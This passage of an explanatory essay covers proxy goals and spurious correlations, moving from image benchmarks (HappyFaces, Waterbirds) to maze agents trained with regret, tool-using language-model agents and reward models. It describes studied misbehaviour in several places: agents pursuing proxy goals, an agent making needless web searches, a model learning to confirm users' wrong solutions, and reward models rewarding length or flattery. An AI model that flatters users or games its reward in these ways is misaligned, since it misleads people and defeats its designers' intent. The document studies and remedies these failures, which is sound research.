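loss of f₁ on the labelled faces + loss of f₂ on the labelled faces + λ · (how closely their answers on the unlabelled faces are related).

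The first two terms force both classifiers to get every labelled face right, so neither can differ from the other by being bad at the task. The third pushes them to disagree wherever the labels don't determine the answer. On HappyFaces, that is only on cross-type pictures, and the easiest way to disagree there is for one classifier to go by the word and the other by the expression. In the second stage, a person looks at a few unlabelled pictures on which the classifiers disagree and gives the right answer. Someone who answers "happy" for a smiling face with SAD written on it has chosen the expression classifier. Aligned AI points out that this answer is more useful than one extra label, because it also settles which task the designers intended for all the other pictures.

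According to Aligned AI, DivDis works best at a mix rate of around 50%, where the word and the expression are statistically independent in the unlabelled pictures. At that rate, a perfect word reader and a perfect expression reader agree on half of the pictures, as two unrelated classifiers would. At a mix rate of 10%, they agree on 90%, so a method that favours unrelated answers steers away from the correct pair of classifiers. Deployed systems are more likely to face low mix rates, since pictures that break a strong pattern tend to be rare.

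Aligned AI therefore scores entries at low mix rates. One score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of pictures right. The other is the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, scaled so that a perfect entry gets 1. The best results Aligned AI reported were a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 on the second score. They came from a comparison that included DivDis and two versions of Aligned AI's own method, which was unpublished at the time. One of those versions was tuned for low mix rates. The post doesn't say which method achieved the best results, but a commenter credits the 0.92 to Aligned AI's algorithm.

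Both numbers should be compared with a baseline of 0.75 rather than zero or one half. Aligned AI warns that mostly random behaviour can score 0.75. Two identical classifiers that both read the word perfectly would also average 0.75, since they would be right about every word and about half of the expressions. Measured from that baseline, 0.925 is 70% of the way to a perfect score, and 0.903 is about 61%.

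Commenters on the post questioned how well the benchmark represents the problem. One noted that Waterbirds is similar but has a few exceptions to the proxy in its training set, and suggested filtering them out to get an equally hard but more natural dataset. Researchers have since tested such a version, though mostly with methods that output a single classifier. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, CVaR DRO gets 58.0% worst-group accuracy on this version, about 12 points more than average-loss training. The gain is hard to attribute to exceptions, since this version has none. The difficult training examples may include many birds on less typical backgrounds, and giving those examples extra weight may make the bird itself more useful to the classifier.

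Another commenter thought the task was closer to clustering than to distribution shift. One could sort the unlabelled faces into four clusters and then see which two also appear in the labelled data. If A is the cluster labelled happy, B the one labelled sad, and C and D the other two, then one classifier counts A and C as happy and the other counts A and D. The commenter didn't expect this method to win, because it ignores the information in the labels about the first two clusters, but thought that a failure would also be informative. It would suggest that the data can be divided in more than two ways, and that a system prepared for every possible division would need more than two classifiers.

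The most important weakness of the approach as a remedy for wrong goals seems to be that it may return no classifier that uses the intended feature. HappyFaces was built with two candidate features. The wolf pictures would have many more, such as the snow, the brightness of the lower edge, the animal's colouring and its muzzle, so a method that returns two classifiers might return one that uses snow and one that uses brightness. The person choosing between them would then have no good option. Training more classifiers helps only if the network can find the intended feature, and each additional classifier gives the person more to compare.

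In a third exchange, someone organising a competition around the benchmark asked how to stop entrants from cheating by cropping the pictures and training one classifier on the part with the word and another on the part with the face. Aligned AI suggested asking them not to, since cropping would use the entrant's own knowledge of what the features are. The commenter who had proposed clustering replied that somebody buying a safety product from a start-up would want it to contain as much of that kind of knowledge as possible. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers with this knowledge, and described the benchmark as a toy model of something to run on top of their work while monitoring a deployed system, to detect when two features that had always occurred together stop doing so.

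## Run the same test on agents and language models

For an agent, the counterpart of a conflict group is a situation in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved. The rest of the procedure carries over piece by piece:

| Image benchmark | Test for an agent |
|---|---|
| One picture | One level, such as a maze |
| Conflict group | Levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour |
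| Worst-group loss | Worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable return |
| Share of answers that match the background | Return measured by the proxy goal |

The last row is easier to fill in for an agent, because an agent that fails usually does something else instead. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses this to test robot policies that act on a written instruction and a camera image. In training, each task appears with an irrelevant visual cue. In the test, the cue for one task appears with the instruction for another. The paper reports the success rate on these crossed pairs and a *shortcut rate*, the share of crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. No episode can count toward both rates. Suppose two policies each succeed in 40% of crossed episodes, with shortcut rates of 55% and 5%. Worst-group accuracy would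 rank them equal, although the first usually attempts the cue's task when it fails and the second rarely does.

### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the formal version. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Regret is then

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Distinguishing levels again make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. On these levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall more than C short of the best return on the true goal. On the other levels, called *non-distinguishing*, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

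Take a mouse in a maze that earns 1 for reaching the cheese. In ordinary levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and in distinguishing levels it is somewhere else. Let α be 1% and β be 90%. One policy always goes to the corner and occasionally runs into the cheese on the way. Another goes to the cheese but is a little clumsy. The returns here are invented for the example:

| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese, clumsily |
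|---|---|---|
| Return, cheese in the corner | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Return, cheese elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Average return in training | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| Average return in deployment | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Training for average return favours the policy with the wrong goal. Theorem 1 generalises this. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In the example it loses 0.009 in training and 0.81 in deployment.

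The theorem matters because real training always stops somewhat short of the optimum. It shows only that training might return a policy with the wrong goal, and it doesn't cover the inductive biases that determine which policy training returns.

Theorem 2 instead concerns training that minimises worst-case regret. Any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best return under every mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in each one. Regret in deployment is an average over levels, so it can't exceed regret in the worst level. The corner policy has a regret of 0.90, so it doesn't qualify for any small ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every mixture must be within ε of the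 smallest possible worst-case regret. Both results cover only levels in the space the designers defined.

### Why worst-case return isn't enough

Maximising the return in the worst level, without considering regret, can fail to distinguish between policies. If the example had a third kind of maze, in which walls cut the cheese off completely, every policy would get zero return there, so the worst-case return would be zero for both policies. Their regret in that maze would also be zero, because no policy could do better, so their worst-case regrets would stay at 0.90 and 0.02.

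This problem appeared when Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran training methods that use an *adversary*, an algorithm that chooses training levels by looking for ones with a low return. In the corner game, for most training mixtures, around 80% of the levels the adversary stored were mazes with no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels drawn at random. The trained agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner, probably because an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from.

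### Mice, keys and chests

For the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on small grids with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mixture and maximised average return. The right-hand column gives roughly the share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training stopped producing agents with the wrong goal.

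| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests (only chests earn a reward) | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

So the 2% that made the CoinRun failure much rarer is not a general rule. The dish game could differ partly because its proxy is so visible. The agent's input repeats the dish's position in six channels and gives the cheese's position in one. When the experimenters cut the dish to one channel, ordinary training was somewhat robust even with very few distinguishing levels, and adding channels made it much more likely to fail. The proxy's share of training and how easy it is to learn both matter, as Bell and colleagues argue for images.

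The regret-based methods use an adversary that stores 4,096 levels and prioritizes those on which the current agent's regret is highest. One of them, PLR⊥, can only replay levels found by random sampling. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels, so it can produce more levels of a rare kind. In the corner game, all of these methods avoided the wrong goal with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with an exact measure of regret avoided it in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

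Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return for each level, which the experimenters computed with a path-finding algorithm. They also tried estimating it as the highest return that any run had achieved in the level during training. That worked less well, and in the keys game ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to reach by luck in a maze with only three chests, so the estimate was probably too low, which made regret look small in the levels where the agent was going wrong.

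The adversary also needs a source of conflict levels. When their share was zero, the methods failed unless the edits could move the cheese or change the number of keys. Training longer was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training with conflict levels at their rarest did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

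These experiments meet the goal condition better than most work on images because Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents on the proxy goal. Agents trained in the ordinary way kept high returns in ordinary levels, and where they did badly on the true goal in distinguishing levels, they did well on the proxy. The keys game has no simple proxy reward, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. An agent that couldn't navigate unfamiliar mazes would not have produced these results.

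### How far the parallel with group DRO goes

Theorem 2 uses the same reasoning as group DRO, with worst-case regret in place of the worst group's loss as the ceiling.

On Waterbirds, loss and regret coincide, because all the pictures in a group have the same right answer and a classifier that only had to handle that group could reach zero loss. FMoW's groups, however, are world regions that each contain many kinds of building. If one region's satellite images are blurrier than the rest, its loss stays high whatever the model does, and the region has the same effect as the walled-off maze. Minimising the worst region's loss then gives no reason to reduce the loss in other regions below the blurry region's.

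A mouse that sees the whole maze can be optimal in every level. In Waterbirds, some birds are hard to make out, so no classifier reaches zero loss in all groups. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that see only part of the level, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, with the cheese on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse has one chance to choose. The best it can do is toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of 0.5 in each. Now add a third maze that it sees perfectly. A policy that tosses a coin in the first two mazes and goes to the wrong place half the time in the third still has a worst-case regret of 0.5, so it counts as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement of the objective that could fix this.

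Unlike group DRO, the adversary needs neither the name of the proxy nor a list of conflict levels, which is an advantage against proxies that nobody has thought of. It does need a generator that can produce conflict levels, a reward that is correct in them, and a decent estimate of the best return. Image methods that look for difficult examples without labels, such as CVaR DRO, have had less success. A picture with a high loss may simply be blurred or mislabelled, whereas a maze with high regret is one that some policy could have solved, provided the estimate is good.

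### Needless searches

Nobody has a generator of all possible requests to a language model, and experimenters usually plant a cue themselves. *Spurious Tool Use* does this with an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The agent can search the web or run Python code. The training set has 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from code. In each training run, the experimenters added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

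With the cue on the factual questions, the conflict group is mathematics questions with the cue, and training contains none. "Search when the question needs facts" and "search when the cue is there" therefore fit the training data equally well, as snow and wolves did. For the test, the experimenters took each mathematics question with and without the cue and measured

ΔSearch = search rate with the cue − search rate without it.

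This applies the background swap from the image benchmarks to questions. The table gives results on held-out questions from DeepMath, the training source, and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems the agent had not trained on. Each cell shows the figure with the cue, then without it.

| Cue in training and test | DeepMath, searches | GSM8K, searches | GSM8K, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marker imitating an entry in a web index | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% | 83.0%, 84.4% |
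| A tag with the word "reference" | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% | 86.4%, 89.2% |
| An instruction to put the answer between answer tags | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% | 81.6%, 93.4% |

The largest rise in search rate is 39.2 points, for the web-index marker on GSM8K. Agents trained on the same questions without a cue changed their search rate by less than 2 points when the cue appeared, so the effect comes from the training, not from the cue's wording alone.

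Accuracy was a poor guide to how often the agent took the shortcut of searching the web. Searching doesn't help with GSM8K's math word problems, but it rarely does harm, because the agent can ignore what it finds. The web-index marker led the agent to search on two in five problems while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, which an evaluator who checked only final answers would have taken for noise. The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy by 11.8 points with a search rate of 9.5%, so most of that loss must have come from something other than searching.

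This also limits what regret training could do here. The theorems define regret by the reward the designers wrote. That reward covers only results, and the conflict is between behaviours, so a needless search followed by the right answer has no regret. An adversary looking for high regret would therefore have little reason to pick these questions.

The agent still solves most of the problems, but it adds a pointless step to some of them. That looks more like a habit triggered by a cue than a wrong goal competing with the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would class it as a shortcut policy.

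### The tool it hadn't learned to use

In the other direction, the experimenters put code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, on the mathematics questions and then tested whether those cues led to needless Python code on factual questions. This time the cues had little effect. On held-out factual questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points, and a tag with the word "code" raised it by 0.7. The first line of a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but the same line raised it by 4.1 for an agent trained without the cue and by 3.4 for the untrained model.

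*Spurious Tool Use* attributes the asymmetry to competence. Over 30 training steps, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on mathematics. The agent seems to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. If so, the usual hope that more capable agents will have fewer such faults is wrong, and training that improves tool use could also create the shortcuts.

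The cue's meaning also mattered. When the experimenters swapped the cues, putting the code-related ones on the factual questions, the agent learned to search just as reliably, but the cues raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A marker that mentions the web is easier to associate with searching. The language model may have picked up that association from ordinary text, as the models in the zero-shot Waterbirds tests probably did with ducks and water.

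I would be careful with the word "competence" here, though.

The untrained model answered 58% of the DeepMath questions correctly and only 25% of the factual ones, so by that measure it was more competent at mathematics. However, training improved its accuracy by different amounts on the two kinds of question. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies rewarded behaviour, and searching became much more rewarding during training, while running code apparently did not. The study compares only two tools on two kinds of question, with one training run per condition, so other differences between searching and coding could explain the result.

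### Exceptions and a penalty

The experimenters then weakened the correlation for the answer-tag cue by including mathematics questions among those with the cue. The table gives ΔSearch on DeepMath.

| Share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual | Rise in needless searches |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
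| 50% | 2.1 points |

The shortcut persisted when a fifth of the cue-bearing questions were exceptions and disappeared when three tenths were. In the mazes, far fewer exceptions were enough to remove it, probably because a mouse that goes to the wrong corner gets no reward, whereas an agent that searches needlessly on a mathematics question usually still gets its reward. The exceptions therefore provide little evidence against the proxy, even when there are many.

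The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* adds that evidence to the reward. For every tool call, another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. Each unnecessary call lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, ΔSearch on mathematics was between 0.0 and 0.3 points for all three cues, and mathematics accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

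The judge doesn't need to know the cue, which makes the remedy attractive for proxies that nobody has identified. But the training data with a perfectly correlated cue contain no mathematics question with the cue, so the penalty never acted on a conflict example. It must have worked through the other questions, perhaps by making the agent more reluctant to search in general. The study reports results with the penalty only for mathematics, where an agent that had stopped searching would get the same zeros. The study would also need to test whether the agent still searches for facts that it doesn't know.

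Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's response to a cue. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trains a model to rate image quality and plants four cues that either track the human ratings or are independent of them. The initial model was already sensitive to some cues. Training with independent cues reduced the shifts they caused in its ratings to below 0.01, while training with correlated cues raised them above 1.3. On test images where the cues tracked quality, training with correlated cues improved the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.026 to 0.069. When the experimenters reversed the cues, every model trained this way did worse than its control. Testing only on images where the cues tracked quality would have made the models that relied on them look better.

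### Cues planted in fine-tuning

Language models also pick up proxies from ordinary supervised training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Whether a review mentions ambiance can't separate a 3 from a 4, so the full text is the better guide even in training, as the bird is in Waterbirds. The model was still less accurate on the reversed reviews than one trained without the correlation.

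As a remedy, they added an instruction during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, and left it out at test time. The best version recovered most of the lost accuracy. The idea is that if the prompt already asks for the behaviour, training is less likely to make it the model's default. Instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly in the untrained model also worked better, with a correlation of 0.90 across those they tried.

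Inoculation needs much less labelling than group DRO, since one sentence replaces a group label on every example, but it still requires knowing the proxy. Instructions about a different concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than instructions about ambiance. Telling the model at test time that a review of any category can have any score made only a small difference.

Another of their experiments is closer to a test of goals. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposes a solution. The user was always right in training, and the model learned to praise the user and then work through the problem. "Check the solution" and "agree with the user" fit these data equally well, like the two possible goals in CoinRun. At test time, the experimenters counted how often the model confirmed a wrong solution from the user,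 and how often it answered correctly when the user proposed nothing. These two counts measure capability separately from the goal the model seems to follow, which a worst-group score alone does not.

Most training instructions to assume that the user was right made the model less likely to confirm wrong solutions later, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave". Warning the model at test time that the user might be wrong reduced its agreement only slightly. Under the quick-tuning definition, a better prompt can show that a model is capable of the intended task, but here testing with prompts alone would have underestimated what the model could do.

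Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, ran a broader comparison with less clear results. They trained Llama models of three sizes on nine contaminated datasets, using supervised fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences between answers, and training 162 models in all. Either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading cue or restriction, such as an irrelevant date in correct answers about a document, or arithmetic problems whose answers were all between 1 and 5. More contamination often lowered accuracy, but it sometimes improved supervised fine-tuning on the restricted arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning did better at questions about documents, scoring roughly 0.40 to 0.48 against 0.30 to 0.34 in several settings, while the preference methods did better at arithmetic.

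The test is the weak part of this design for studying proxies. Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy on a wider range of examples than the training data, but did not build a conflict group for each cue. A model that adds dates everywhere and still answers correctly would lose no accuracy, and a model that never learned the task would look like one that had learned the cue. This may partly explain the mixed results across nine datasets and several kinds of cue.

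### Proxies in the reward itself

A *reward model* joins the image benchmarks to the agents, because it is a classifier whose output becomes another system's goal. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and then use its scores as the reward for a language model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard version. If the model gives the preferred answer a score r_w and the other a score r_l, the probability that it assigns to the human choice is

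exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)).

Length is a well-known proxy for quality in reward models, because people often prefer longer answers, which are often more thorough. The conflict group is the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Suppose a reward model scores the shorter answer 0.5 points higher on quality but adds 1 point to the longer one for its length. Then r_w − r_l is −0.5, the model gives the human choice a probability of 38%, and it picks the wrong answer. A language model trained on these scores will learn to write longer answers than it should. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is not goal misgeneralization, because longer answers do earn more of the reward the language model was trained on, and the generalisation error is in the reward model.

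Yang and colleagues try to remove such proxies without naming them. Their method splits the network's representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one. They train an extra component to predict people's preferences from the other part, and train the representation to make that prediction impossible. They report that the resulting reward models are less sensitive to length and flattery, and that language models trained with them perform better.

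It isn't clear, though, why this objective should sort length into the unused part. If longer answers are preferred more often in the training data, length predicts preference, and a procedure that clears everything predictive out of the unused part should push length towards the part that sets the reward. The objective also penalises the reward part for keeping more information than it needs, and this penalty may be what removes length in practice. A direct test could compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs in which the shorter answer is better with its accuracy on matched pairs in which the longer one is.
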